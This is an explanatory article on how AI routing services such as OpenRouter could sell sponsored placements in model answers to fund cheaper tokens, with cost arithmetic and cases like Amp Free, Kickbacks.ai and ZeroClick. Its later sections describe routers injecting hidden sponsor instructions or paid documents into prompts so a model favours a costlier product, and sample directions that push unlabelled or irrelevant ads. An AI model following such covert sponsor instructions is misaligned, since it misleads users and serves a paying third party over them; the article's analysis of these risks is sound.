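# Sponsored Results in AI Model Outputs: How Routing Services Could Sell Placements for Cheaper Tokens

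## What a router does and what a sponsored answer would be

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to answer requests in writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models over the internet, and application developers can send requests directly to them. Many developers instead use a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many models and returns the answer. A router lets developers use hundreds of models through one account and one request format, so they don't have to rewrite their applications each time a better or cheaper model comes out.

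A router could also sell advertisers a place in the answer and pass some of the money on to developers as lower prices. As of early December 2026, no large router has announced such placements, and news coverage has not identified one that sells them. But the technology to do this exists, and other kinds of AI product are already funded by advertising.

### Tokens and what they cost

Models handle text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining tokens*, describes how software usually builds a vocabulary of tokens. It starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as one token and rare ones as several. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word, so a 1,500-word article is roughly 2,000 tokens.

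Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Sellers price it per million tokens, with one rate for input and a higher one for output. Input is everything the application sends, including the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents the model should consult. Output is everything the model writes, including the long working notes that "reasoning" models produce and users often never see. Output costs more because a model can read a whole prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time.

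Rijo (2026), in *Explaining inference cost*, prices a request of 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens at October 2026 rates. Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so the request costs $0.00045. Google's Gemini 4 Argon charges $2 and $10, so the same request costs about $0.009, twenty times as much. If Argon writes 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before it answers, the cost rises to roughly $0.11. A router that offered to cover part of an answer's cost from advertising would therefore be offering very different sums from one model to the next.

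### One request, there and back

Suppose a company runs an assistant that helps people build websites, and a user asks where to host a small site for the least money. The application adds its standing instructions and the conversation so far to the question, then sends everything to the router's web address with a key that identifies the developer's account.

The router then decides where to send the bundle. If the developer has named a model, the router only needs to pick an upstream provider, a company that runs that model on its own machines. In a 2025 conference talk, the router executive Alex Atallah said that about 23 providers offered Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct through his service, at different prices and speeds (AI Engineer, *Building OpenRouter*). If the developer leaves the choice of model open, the router evaluates the prompt and matches it with a model according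 to what the developer wants most, such as low cost or a quick reply (Marks 2026, *OpenRouter*). If a provider fails or becomes too expensive, the router can move the request to a fallback.

Once the router has chosen a provider, it rewrites the request in the form that provider expects and sends it on. The provider runs the model and usually returns the answer as a token stream, in pieces sent while the model is still writing. According to OpenAI's technical reference *Streaming events*, each piece contains an identifier that stays the same for the whole answer, the newly written text, and a field for the reason the model stopped. The router passes each piece to the application, which joins the pieces on the user's screen. The router also counts the tokens and charges the developer's account.

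Encryption protects the connections between the application and the router and between the router and the provider, but the router is an endpoint of both, so it holds requests and answers in memory as plain text. It needs the plain text to judge how hard a prompt is or to convert it to another format. The developer sees only what the router delivers, and the provider sees only what the router forwards, so a dishonest router operator could tamper with anything in the exchange.

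Honest routers also alter the stream. According to OpenRouter's documentation, its service occasionally adds comments, which applications can ignore, to keep the connection from timing out. Atallah described a more substantial change in his talk. To give every model web search, his engineers needed "to transform the outputs on the way to the user", so they built plug-ins to do this. The web-search plug-in attaches source links to the answer while the model is still generating it, and another plug-in could use the same machinery to attach an advertisement.

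Some requests pass through more than one such service. A note titled *Cheaper Inference* describes a discount router of that name, which promises savings of up to 60% and lists two other routers, OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway, among its suppliers. A prompt sent there can pass through three companies before it reaches a model. If the answer contained a sponsored line, the developer might not know which company had inserted it. A company can avoid outside routers by running LiteLLM, an open-source routing package, itself, but it then has to maintain the software. Marks names Netflix and Adobe among LiteLLM's users and gives control over data as one reason large firms choose it.

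### OpenRouter, the largest case

Atallah founded OpenRouter with Louis Vichy in 2023, and the company describes itself as the first and largest marketplace of this kind. In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) reported that it was processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day, from over 400 models, for more than 10 million developers and companies. Marks, in an October profile, counts over 500 models and more than 80 providers.

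According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), OpenRouter's customers used 44 times as many paid tokens in the week of November 16 as in the week of January 5. Their spending rose only 7.6-fold because the average price per token fell by 83%. A router that keeps a small percentage of customers' spending earns less per token as prices fall, which gives it some reason to look for other income.

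On August 19, 2026, the payments company Stripe announced that it had agreed to buy OpenRouter, which investors had valued at $1.3 billion in May. Neither side disclosed the price. Riley (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal*, collected press reports that put it at more than $7 billion (Bloomberg), $7.5 billion (the New York Times) and above $8 billion (Axios). Stripe (2026) announced on November 10 that the purchase was complete.

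Stripe was paying for OpenRouter's position as much as for its product. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* points out that a company between applications and model providers influences which providers get the work, and that Stripe, which already handles payments for AI companies, is now on both sides of the sale. OpenRouter has promised that its routing will keep serving the user. It also has competitors. Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* mentions routing products at Cursor and Databricks and one in development at Ramp, an expense-management company. Because developers can switch routers easily, a rival that used advertising money to undercut the others could win customers quickly, but it could also lose them quickly if its answers got worse.

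### The proposal

An advertiser pays the router, which lowers the price it charges the developer per token. In return, the response includes or favours something it otherwise would not.

Each of these steps has a precedent in the AI business. The clearest precedent for the advertising is ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that by August 31, 2026, ChatGPT's advertisements were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. The nearest example of a third party paying for tokens is cto.new, a free AI agent that writes code. ZeroClick, which supplies its advertisements, claims in its marketing that recommendations for programming tools, shown alongside the ordinary answers, paid for hundreds of billions of tokens. Both applications show advertisements to their own users, which is easier to arrange than advertisements from a router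 that those users have never heard of.

Developers can also get steep discounts in return for something other than money. Tunguz (2026), in *The Ads Model for Prompts Vertically Integrates AI*, reports that Meta charges $1.25 per million input tokens for its model Muse Spark 1.3 if the customer's data stays private, and $0.10, a 92% discount, if the customer lets Meta train on it. No advertiser is involved, but Meta evidently expects some developers to accept such terms for cheaper tokens.

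With a router, the developer gets the discount, but usually someone else sees the advertisement. The user of the website assistant, for example, reads the sponsored answer and may not know that a router exists. Sometimes no person reads the answer. When a coding agent queries a model about which software library to install, an advertisement in the usual sense would have no audience, but influence over which library the agent installs could still be worth a good deal to an advertiser.

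### Three forms of placement

Suppose that, with no sponsor involved, the website assistant's model would recommend Host A, at $4 a month, as the cheapest host that does the job. This is the organic answer. Host B charges $9 a month and is willing to pay for attention.

In the mildest form, the user sees the model's recommendation of Host A unchanged, next to a separate box marked "Sponsored" with an offer from Host B. The router could send the box as an extra field in the response, much as it now sends source links, but the application would have to display it. A developer could take the discount and drop the field, so the router would need some way to check that the box was shown.

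Sponsored wording inside the answer needs no special support from the application, which displays whatever text arrives. For example, the model's text might recommend Host A and then add, "Host B is also worth a look, and has an offer this week." The sponsored wording may or may not be labeled. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been wary of this form. In an interview that the research firm SemiAnalysis quotes, he said that OpenAI "would hate to ever modify anything in the stream" of a model's answer.

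In the remaining form, the advertiser buys the assistant's choice, and nothing is added to the answer that a reader could point to. The assistant recommends Host B. It may give only true reasons, such as good support and a long record, and leave out the price difference. *If we use AI to make decisions for us* (2025) helps explain why this form could become tempting. According to the essay, advertisements work in web search because users see paid results among unpaid ones and choose from them. An assistant that returns one recommendation offers no such list, so an advertiser who wants the sale has to be the one it recommends.

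Not every payment connected with a recommendation buys influence over it. In the same interview Altman floated an arrangement in which OpenAI would take a cut when a user clicks through to a product that the model would have shown anyway, with the same flat rate for everything. If Host A and Host B both pay the same commission, the seller of the answer has little reason to prefer either. (A percentage commission would bring the problem back, since the dearer host would then pay more.)

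### Output integrity and faithfulness

A customer might want two things from a routed answer, output integrity and faithfulness. Output integrity means that the response reaches the customer exactly as the upstream provider produced it. Faithfulness means that the response serves what the user asked for and not the interest of someone else who paid. A response can have either property without the other.

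OpenRouter's web-search plug-in is a case where only integrity fails. The response contains source links that the provider did not put there, so by the strict definition somebody has altered it. But the user got an answer to their question and can now check where the facts came from, so nothing has gone wrong from the user's point of view.

A router could instead leave the answer alone and change the request. Before forwarding the question about hosting, it could add an instruction to recommend Host B where plausible. If the model complies, the router delivers the answer unaltered, so its integrity is intact. But the user, who wanted to spend as little as possible, pays $9 a month when $4 would have been enough. Ji and colleagues describe this kind of harm when they note that a sponsored product comparison may favour a product that fits the user's needs less well. In their setting, the company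 that runs the platform sells the advertising itself, so the harm can occur without any tampering between the user and the model.

The labelled box does best on both counts. It adds something the provider did not write to the response, but the answer itself can stay word for word the same, and the user can tell which part somebody paid for. Sponsored wording breaks integrity if the router inserts it but not if the router gets the model to write it, although the user reads the same sentence either way. A paid recommendation of Host B can also pass through unchanged, so if the provider digitally signed every answer to prove that nobody had altered it on the way, the signature would still be valid.

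## How much inference an advertisement can pay for

Advertisers often buy showings by the thousand, at a price called the CPM. At a $25 CPM, the figure Rijo uses for chatbot advertising, each showing brings in 2.5 cents. That is much more than some AI requests cost and much less than others.

The request priced earlier has a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. One showing pays for about 56 such requests on Haiku 5.5, or nearly three on Gemini 4 Argon. If Argon first writes 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, one showing covers less than a quarter of that request's cost.

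A router couldn't sell an advertisement on every answer, because few companies would pay to appear beside something like a corrected spreadsheet formula. Figures from Koah, an advertising network for AI applications, give a rough idea of a realistic share. According to Tunguz, it processed more than 170 million queries in a year and showed 35 million advertisements, or about one for every five queries. The table shows how much of the token bill advertising would cover at that rate, and at a higher and a lower one.

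| Request | Cost | Ad on every request | Ad on one in 5 | Ad on one in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.00045 | 56 times the cost | 11 times the cost | 1.1 times the cost |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $0.009 | 2.8 times the cost | 56% | 6% |
| Argon with 10,000 reasoning tokens | $0.11 | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume a high price for advertisements and count all the revenue towards tokens. In another post, Tunguz puts Google's search advertisements at a $38.40 CPM but its display advertisements, which appear on other companies' websites, at only $3.12. At the display rate, an advertisement on every Argon request would cover only about a third of the cost. The ad exchange and the router would also both want a share of the revenue. If half of it reached the developer, an advertisement on one request in five would pay for a 28% discount on Argon at the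 table's price.

Tunguz himself is more optimistic. He calculates that one search advertisement per user every 39 minutes, or one display advertisement every three minutes, would pay for a trillion-parameter model. He assumes that 300 people share four Nvidia B200 chips, which rent for $4.50 an hour each, so an hour of use costs 6 cents per person. But that figure covers only hardware, and it assumes a company that runs an open model itself and keeps the chips reasonably busy. A router pays the upstream provider's price, which normally has to cover idle machines, staff and profit as well. The same advertising revenue therefore buys less inference for a router than for a company that runs its own models.

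### What a router earns without advertising

Routers currently earn little by comparison. OpenRouter's *Pricing* page lists a fee of 5.5% on credit purchases under its Standard plan and 8% under its Business plan. Customers who bring their own keys, and so pay the model provider directly, owe nothing on the first $25,000 of usage each month and 5% after that.

A 5.5% fee on the $0.009 Argon request is about a twentieth of a cent. Showing one advertisement at 2.5 cents brings in as much as the fee on 50 of those requests, or on about 1,000 of the Haiku requests. A router that kept all the advertising money could double its income from Argon traffic by placing an advertisement on one request in 50.

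A routing service could also use advertising revenue to undercut its rivals. Suppose it stops charging its fee, sells Argon at 25% below the provider's price, and places an advertisement on one request in five. It collects an average of half a cent per request from advertisers, spends a little under half of that on the discount, and keeps about $0.00275, more than five times the fee it gave up. If each request uses 10,000 reasoning tokens, the same offer loses money, because the discount costs 2.7 cents per request and advertising brings in only half a cent.

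Falling token prices make selling placements more tempting because they reduce what a routing service earns from a percentage fee. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* estimates that OpenRouter's income per token fell about 60% as developers moved easy and medium-difficulty work to much cheaper open models. Advertising prices don't have to fall with token prices, since an advertiser trying to reach someone choosing a web host has little reason to care what the answer cost to produce.

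### Requests that no person reads

This assumes that a person sees the advertisement. Much of the traffic through a router comes from software, and an advertisement shown to software is worth almost nothing.

A coding agent fixing a fault for a developer might send 40 requests to a model as it reads files, makes changes and runs tests. Even if each request is as small as the example request, the job costs 36 cents on Argon. The developer may read only the final message. In that case, one showing of an ad there covers 7% of the bill, and ads in the other 39 answers would reach no one.

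Some of those answers may still decide a purchase. Tunguz gives the example of a developer who is building an application that must store conversation history and asks which database to use. In his view, agentic coding is the only place where a vendor can appear at exactly that moment. He reports that 7.5% of people who see Koah's advertisements click on them, four to five times the usual rate for display advertising. At a $25 CPM, each click costs 33 cents, which is cheap if it leads to a database subscription.

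When an agent makes the choice, nobody clicks an advertisement, but the company still makes a sale. Suppose a database company will pay $60 for a new customer. If paid influence over the agent's choice wins one extra customer per 1,000 relevant requests, the company can afford 6 cents per relevant request, more than twice the price of showing an advertisement to a person. It would pay nothing for other requests, such as those to rename a variable. A router with mostly automated traffic would therefore earn advertising money only from the few answers where a recommendation can change what somebody buys, and only if the paid influence changed the recommendation.

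Payment by result is already common where people do read the answers. Ji and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that most ChatGPT campaigns bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. An exchange's auction would have to compare these bids with bids for showings alone.

### Amp Free

The best evidence on whether advertising can pay for a developer's tokens comes from Amp, a coding agent made by the software company Sourcegraph. In October 2025 Sourcegraph introduced Amp Free, which cost users nothing and carried advertisements.

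Amp (2025) named 13 launch advertisers, all sellers of developer tools or infrastructure, including the database company PlanetScale and the login service WorkOS. It matched advertisements to the code a user was working on, and the user could ask the agent to try an advertiser's product in that code. Amp promised to show the advertisements separately and never to let them influence the agent's responses.

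Amp kept costs down by buying cheap tokens. It used open models, leading models that could read only limited amounts of text at once, and unreleased models that their makers wanted to test. It bought spare capacity from several providers at a discount, so it couldn't promise users any particular model. Amp was in much the same position as a router, buying from several upstream providers and looking for someone other than the user to pay.

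At first, users also had to let their data be used for training. Amp dropped that condition after a week, on October 22, explaining that "ads alone cover our costs." In November, The Information reported that the approach seemed to be working and suggested that bigger rivals might sell advertisements too.

Amp later made its full agent, which ran on Anthropic's much more capable Opus 4.5, available in the free version. Advertising sales kept growing and reached a rate of more than $10 million a year, but Amp then removed the advertisements.

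Amp gave two reasons. The first was that Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex, released from late November 2025 onwards, had changed what developers expected of an agent, and advertisements "just don't pay for enough frontier tokens to make a difference." Amp also expected token use to keep rising. The second was competition from OpenAI, whose $20-a-month subscription seemed to include more than $1,000 worth of tokens. Amp told users that OpenAI's subscription was a better choice if cost was their main concern.

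The size of Amp's free allowance makes the first reason easy to understand. Many users had $10 of free usage a day. At a $25 CPM, Amp would have to show a user 400 advertisements to earn $10, or one every 72 seconds through an eight-hour working day. Annual sales of $10 million, or about $27,400 a day, would cover the full allowance of roughly 2,700 people. Most users probably didn't spend all of it, and Amp may have paid less than list price for the tokens, but the gap is still large. Amp kept the allowance for most users after the advertisements ended, but by May 23, 2026, it was pausing or reducing the allowance for more of them.

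Amp's experience doesn't rule out an ad-funded router. Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than the model it replaced, so the same advertising money now buys more inference from a small model than it did when Amp gave up. The $20 subscription is also less of a threat to a router, because a company generally can't use a personal plan to run an application for its own customers. But Amp had willing advertisers and an audience of developers with money to spend, and it could show the advertisements on its own screen, which a router would not have at first.

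### Kickbacks.ai

Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space company Varda, made an extension called Kickbacks.ai that places advertisements outside the model's answer and leaves the answer unchanged. While Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code works, it displays a changing word such as "Percolating." The extension replaces that word with an advertiser's message and gives the developer using it half the revenue.

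The idea spread quickly after its launch around June 1, 2026, but the early earnings are weak evidence of what advertisers would pay. AI Wait Slots Weekly, a newsletter covering this small market, relays one user's report of earning $4.43 from 407 showings in three hours. If that was the user's half of the ad revenue, it implies a CPM of about $22. But Wolfe writes in *Get Paid for Waiting* that Kickbacks had no real advertisers at launch and wasn't yet paying anyone.

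Actual payments were smaller. Two weeks after McCalip had the idea, Union Press cited Kickbacks' own figures showing that more than 16,000 people had earned an average of about $5 each, and that most had not reached the $10 minimum for withdrawals. By the time of AdExchanger's *Kickbacks Takes An Outsider's View While Bringing Ads To AI Agents*, McCalip was reporting 5,000 to 10,000 daily users and average payouts of about $25 a month, with the top tenth making $75. The average payout would cover a basic subscription to a coding agent, or about 230 of the Argon requests with long reasoning, which a busy agent could make in a day.

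McCalip hopes to raise the payouts by letting users share their prompts with advertisers. The current advertisements are untargeted. He estimates that CPMs would be up to five times higher for users who agree to targeting.

Paying people to see advertisements also gives them a reason to fake their viewing. Union Press reports that so many users did this that McCalip banned accounts in bulk and capped earnings at $5 an hour. He told AdExchanger that bots are easy to spot because they don't stop for meals or change their behavior at night.

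A router would have more trouble because it can see only the developer's traffic, not the user's screen. Suppose it credited developers with 1.25 cents for each advertisement delivered. A script could send Haiku requests at $0.00045 each, discard the answers, and collect about 28 times their cost in credit. Capping the credit at the cost of the request would remove the profit, but the developer would still get free tokens and the advertiser would still pay for advertisements that nobody saw.

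### ChatGPT's advertising revenue

ChatGPT has by far the largest advertising business of any chatbot for which figures are available. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in early December that ChatGPT's ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on November 30, up from $2 billion before the holiday period and $1 billion in August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the latest figure may reflect a seasonal peak. Days before the August figure was announced, agencies complained on LinkedIn that they saw no results from the advertisements, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

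Even at $3 billion, advertising is only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, based on the total in EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At its rate before the holidays, advertising is about 4%.

Advertising revenue is also small per user. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports more than a billion weekly users, so $2 billion a year is about $2 per user, or 4 cents a week. At list prices, that would buy four Argon requests a week or about 85 Haiku requests. OpenAI earns more than this on average from people who see advertisements, since subscribers to its more expensive plans see none. It also pays less than list price to run its own models. Still, the revenue is enough for a free service built on cheap models, but far less than the cost of unlimited use of the best ones.

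### Trading data for a discount

Meta offers cheaper tokens to customers who let it train on their data, which is an alternative to funding tokens with advertisements. Its *Models* page lists this discount as the Contributor tier. Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) reports that the price of output falls from $4.25 to $0.20 per million tokens, an even larger cut than the 92% on input.

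For the example request, the cost falls from about 0.46 cents to 0.03 cents. That saves the customer 0.43 cents per request, nearly as much as an advertisement on one request in five would bring in. With 10,000 reasoning tokens, the saving rises to 4.5 cents, assuming Meta bills reasoning as output, as OpenAI does. That is almost twice the 2.5 cents that one showing is worth at a $25 CPM.

The data discount therefore grows with the length of the work, unlike the income from an advertisement. The discount also applies when no person reads the answer. A long record of an agent's attempts to repair a program has no value as advertising space, but it may be what a company needs to train the next agent. Shopifreaks' *Meta discounts Muse Spark by about 95%* (2026) also reports that Meta has had trouble finding training data elsewhere and in June paused a project to track its own employees' computer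 use.

Tunguz treats the price gap as the market price of prompt data, which he puts at $1.24 per million tokens. He may be reading too much into the gap, because Meta started charging businesses for a model only in July 2026 (Quartz, 2026), and a newcomer has reasons to sell cheaply that are unrelated to data. Contributor customers are also limited to 100 requests a minute, compared with 3,000 at the standard price, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* page.

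A developer who handles medical or legal records probably couldn't accept Meta's terms. For other developers, an ad-funded router would have to compete with a discount of more than 90% that doesn't change the answer.

### Who gains and who loses

These cases show how much money advertising can raise, but not who is better off once a company adjusts its prices and service to the new income. Ji and colleagues address that question with a mathematical model of a company that sells access to an AI system and has no competitors.

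Consumers in the model differ in one respect, how much they value quality. Each has a value θ, spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the company can't observe. The company offers a menu of plans, each with a quality q, an amount of advertising α between 0 and 1, and a price T. A consumer's benefit from a plan is

θ × q × (1 − δα) − T

where δ is the share of the answer's usefulness that a full load of advertising destroys. This loss may come from slanted recommendations, or from users who trust the answers less or tell the assistant less about themselves. Providing quality q costs the company q²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last. Advertising revenue has one part that depends only on the amount of advertising and another, λqα, that rises with quality, on the theory that a better assistant learns more about what the user wants and can match advertisements more closely.

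Without advertising, the company gives the lower half of consumers nothing useful. If it improves the plan meant for a consumer with value θ, it can charge that consumer θ more per unit of quality. But the share 1 − θ of consumers who value quality more now find that cheaper plan more attractive, so the company has to lower their prices to keep them from switching. The net gain is θ − (1 − θ), or 2θ − 1, which is negative when θ is below one half.

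Advertising changes the sum, because a better plan at the bottom now earns advertising money as well. In one of the paper's illustrations, a full load of advertising destroys 60% of an answer's usefulness (δ = 0.6), λ is 0.2, and the part of advertising revenue that doesn't depend on quality is set by a third parameter at 0.15. The formulas then divide consumers as follows:

| Consumers, from lowest to highest value placed on quality | What they get | Compared with no advertising |
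|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Nothing useful | No change |
| Next 42% | Useful service with full advertising | Better off |
| Next 18% | Some advertising, lower quality than before | Worse off |
| Top 15% | The same ad-free service at a higher price | Worse off |

The top group sees no advertisements but still loses. The middle plans, which are these consumers' alternative, have become worse, so the company can charge them more. The price rises by about 5% for the consumer who values quality most. The sum of the company's profit and consumers' benefit always rises within the range of values studied, but consumers as a group can still lose.

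The gain at the bottom depends on λ. If better answers don't make advertising more valuable, the company still shows advertisements to the lower half but has no reason to give them a useful service. Ji and colleagues point out that Google and Microsoft use conversation content to match advertisements, but acknowledge that this doesn't show that better service raises revenue.

A limit on advertising can help consumers in the model, though not always. In an example where a full load destroys 90% of an answer's usefulness, consumers' total benefit is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a complete ban, and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the full load. The cap makes the cheaper plans more useful, which helps the people on them and forces the company to offer its premium customers a better deal. A ban removes the money that paid for the lowest level of service. But in the 60% example, where some consumers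 get no useful service even with advertising, a slight cap does harm because it reduces the funding and leaves more people with no useful service.

Unlike this company, a router has competitors, and a developer who doesn't want advertisements can buy directly from the model provider, so the router would struggle to raise the price of an ad-free plan. That should protect the people at the top of the table. The users who see the advertisements have less protection, because they get the worse answers while the developer gets the discount. In the model, one person gets both and rejects the plan if the trade isn't worth it. A developer will care if users complain or leave, but if they don't notice the difference, the developer may accept more advertising than the users would have chosen.

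### The case that advertisements widen access

Companies that sell advertising in AI products defend it mainly by saying it widens access. OpenAI says its ad-supported free tier helps keep ChatGPT available to its billion weekly users. Amp said it wanted to make programming with agents accessible to everyone. ZeroClick makes the same argument for its partnership with AskCodi, a coding service that gives developers free access to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and others in one place. AskCodi may be the closest existing product to an ad-funded router, although it is a coding agent with its own users.

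All of these companies earn, or hoped to earn, money from the advertisements. Tunguz, a venture capitalist at Theory Ventures, has argued in several posts that advertising can pay for AI. Their financial interest doesn't make them wrong, and the model partly supports them by showing how people who would otherwise get nothing could receive a useful service. Free access can also shrink when there isn't enough income to fund it. Rijo notes that on October 9, 2026, Google cut free Gemini accounts from three models to one, the small Flash-Lite, and kept the more expensive models for paying customers.

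ChatGPT, however, had a free version for more than three years before it carried advertisements, so advertising didn't create free access, though it may help preserve it. The larger problem for a router is that advertising most easily covers the cost of requests that are already cheap. A developer can buy 1,000 of the example requests on Haiku 5.5 for 45 cents. That is hardly a barrier for a student's project, but a free application with ten million requests a month would owe $4,500 and might welcome a sponsor. The same ten million requests on Argon with long reasoning would cost about $1.1 million. Many developers can't afford that price, and an advertisement on one answer in five would cover only about $50,000 of it.

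## Where sponsored content can enter a response

A sponsor can pay to influence an answer at six points between the user's question and the displayed response. One example illustrates all six. A programmer building a chat application asks a coding assistant which database to use for conversation history. The company that develops the assistant buys its tokens through a router. Without a sponsor, the model would recommend PostgreSQL, which is free and open source. Acmebase, a fictional company, sells a hosted database for $25 a month and wants the assistant to recommend its database instead, or at least mention it.

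| Entry point | What happens to the database question | What the seller of the placement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model or provider | It goes to a company that paid for traffic | Control over routing |
| Instructions in the prompt | The model also reads a line asking it to recommend Acmebase | The request in plain text |
| Documents and tool results | An Acmebase article joins the search results | The request in plain text, or control over the search |
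| Probabilities of the next token | "Acmebase" becomes a likelier word | Control over the running model |
| Finished answer | Acmebase replaces PostgreSQL | The answer in plain text |
| Separate block | An Acmebase box follows the answer | Access to the token stream, and an application that displays the box |

A router that only forwards requests can use every entry point except the probabilities, even with a closed model. The maker of a closed model keeps its weights (the numbers that training produced) private, so the router has no access to the machines that calculate each token's probability. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but a router that forwards requests to another company's copy can't control the probabilities either. It would have to run the model itself or get the provider to cooperate.

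### Paying for the choice of model

A company that sells inference might pay a router to send it more requests. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes how that service chooses a provider when the developer has named only a model. It measures what each provider actually charges, how quickly it starts responding and generates text, how often it fails or rejects requests, and whether its tool calls (the model's requests to run other software) are well formed. The router picks a provider at random for each request, weighted so that those closest to the best on these measures get most of the traffic. The listed factors do not include payments from providers.

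A router could easily favor a provider that pays for placement. Suppose a provider's performance earns it 40% of a model's traffic, and a payment raises this to 45%. Because the router chooses providers at random, no single request would look wrong. Even a developer who knew that the proper share was 40% would need about 400 requests to distinguish the increase from chance. In practice the developer wouldn't know the proper share, which changes within minutes as providers speed up or slow down.

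The payment itself adds no tokens or delay. If the paying provider runs the same model equally well, the programmer still gets the recommendation of PostgreSQL and loses nothing. But the provider may recover its payment by running the model more cheaply. It can quantize an open-weight model, which means storing the weights less precisely, and OpenRouter warns that quantized models may do worse on some prompts.

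Structured data can also be affected, because some providers ignore requests for an answer in a fixed format. OpenRouter avoids those providers for such requests if another provider supports the format. A router that sold traffic would have to keep that filter or break applications that depend on the format.

Moving a conversation from one provider to another also costs money. A provider can cache its processed version of a prompt, which saves work when the next request begins with the same text. OpenRouter therefore keeps a conversation with one provider while the cache is available. If the router sent the programmer's tenth question to a provider that had paid for placement, that provider would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning.

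Acmebase has little use for any of this, because it sells databases, not inference. But a company that makes both a model and a database could pay to receive questions about databases when a developer lets the router choose the model, as OpenRouter allows. If the company's model tended to recommend its own database, the company could buy recommendations this way without anyone altering the prompt or the answer. The programmer couldn't see this happening, but the developer could prevent it by specifying the model.

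### Adding instructions to the prompt

The simplest method for Acmebase is to have the router add an instruction to the request. This works with closed models because the provider can't tell the router's words from the developer's.

ZeroClick sells a version of this method to AI app developers. AdExchanger's *Honey Co-Founder Ryan Hudson Has A New Plan* reports a $55 million investment in ZeroClick and quotes Hudson, the company's founder, predicting that the native form of advertising for AI will be "paid consideration at the reasoning time." According to ZeroClick's *Which ad platforms are designed for AI apps*, the model considers an advertiser's material while it forms the answer. Advertisers bid for clicks, and the app gets a share of the money.

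ZeroClick's developer guide, *Woven Offers*, describes how this works. The application extracts keywords from the user's message, such as "database chat history," and sends them to ZeroClick, which returns a few offers, each with details like a product name, a price and a link. The application adds these offers, with directions for using them, to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. It then calls the model, so the "consideration" is the model reading extra text in its prompt.

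The guide includes four sample sets of directions. In the mildest, the model answers from its own knowledge and then lists sponsored products in a separate section, so Acmebase would appear below an unchanged recommendation of PostgreSQL. In another, the model mixes sponsored products with its own picks in a single list. A third limits the model to sponsored products, which would leave PostgreSQL out. The most aggressive requires the model to include some offers even if they aren't directly relevant, by finding "a creative connection," so Acmebase could appear in an answer about a spelling mistake.

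These samples seem to conflict with ZeroClick's marketing, which promises that every ad is clearly marked and that no ad appears without a match. The directions for the mixed list include no instruction to label anything, and only a link distinguishes the sponsored items from the others. On its *REST API* page, ZeroClick also tells developers that they will "still get ads" when there is no relevant query. ZeroClick calls the directions starting points and suggests using the separate section where compliance matters, so whether the user sees a label depends on the developer.

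Each offer adds roughly 200 to 400 tokens. Three offers would raise the cost of the 2,000-token example request by 13% to 27% on either Haiku 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, not counting any text the model writes about them. The user also waits longer, because the application fetches the offers before it calls the model.

Losing the cache discount can cost more than the offers themselves. A provider can normally reuse a cached prompt only up to the first word that differs from the previous request. In ZeroClick's sample code, the offers come at the end of the system prompt, before the conversation. If they change with each question, the provider has to process the whole conversation again. On Argon, 30,000 tokens of conversation cost 6 cents without a cache discount, more than twice what one showing earns at a $25 CPM. A router could preserve most of the cache by putting the offers after the newest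 question.

An added instruction is less likely than other methods to break the format of an answer, because the model fits the sponsor in as it writes. If the assistant asks for a data record with one field for the database's name, the model can return a valid record that names Acmebase. The model can also write working code that uses the sponsor's product. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, call this product placement and give the example of a coding assistant instructed to use commercial software instead of an open-source alternative. The programmer might not learn that Acmebase costs money until after building the application around it.

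A router would need the developer's help to use ZeroClick, because it normally deals with the developer's server rather than the user's device. ZeroClick asks for the end user's IP address and browser details when it selects offers, and it accepts reports that an offer was shown only if they come from the user's device.

### Supplying sponsored documents

Models often look up material before answering, and Wu and Bao propose that they look up advertisements in the same way. When the programmer's question arrives, the model starts two searches at the same time, one for ordinary information and one for sponsored material. It can reason about the ordinary results before the system adds the sponsored ones to its prompt. Because the searches run in parallel, the advertisement delays the response only if it takes longer to arrive than everything else.

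Wu and Bao attach conditions to the design. If U measures how useful an answer is, they require

U(answer with ads) ≥ α × U(answer without ads)

where α is a number no greater than 1 that somebody has to choose. Setting it at 0.95 would let advertising destroy 5% of the answer's usefulness. They also want the system to record which sources contributed to each token, so that it can disclose the sponsored parts. That record would be difficult to keep. If the model reads a PostgreSQL manual and an Acmebase article and then writes that hosted databases save maintenance work, the sentence could come from either of them, or from its training.

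A router that runs the web search can supply a sponsored document without the developer's help. OpenRouter offers web search as a tool on its own servers, and a router with such a tool could put an Acmebase article among the results. It could also add the article to the files that the application sends to the model. An article of 1,500 tokens would add 0.3 cents to an Argon request. The programmer might see a link to the article among the answer's sources, but the link wouldn't show that Acmebase had paid for the placement.

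A document inserted by the router can interfere with caching on the next question. The application sends back its own record of the conversation, which doesn't contain the document. Unless the router inserts the same document at the same place every time, the provider can't reuse the cached text that came after it.

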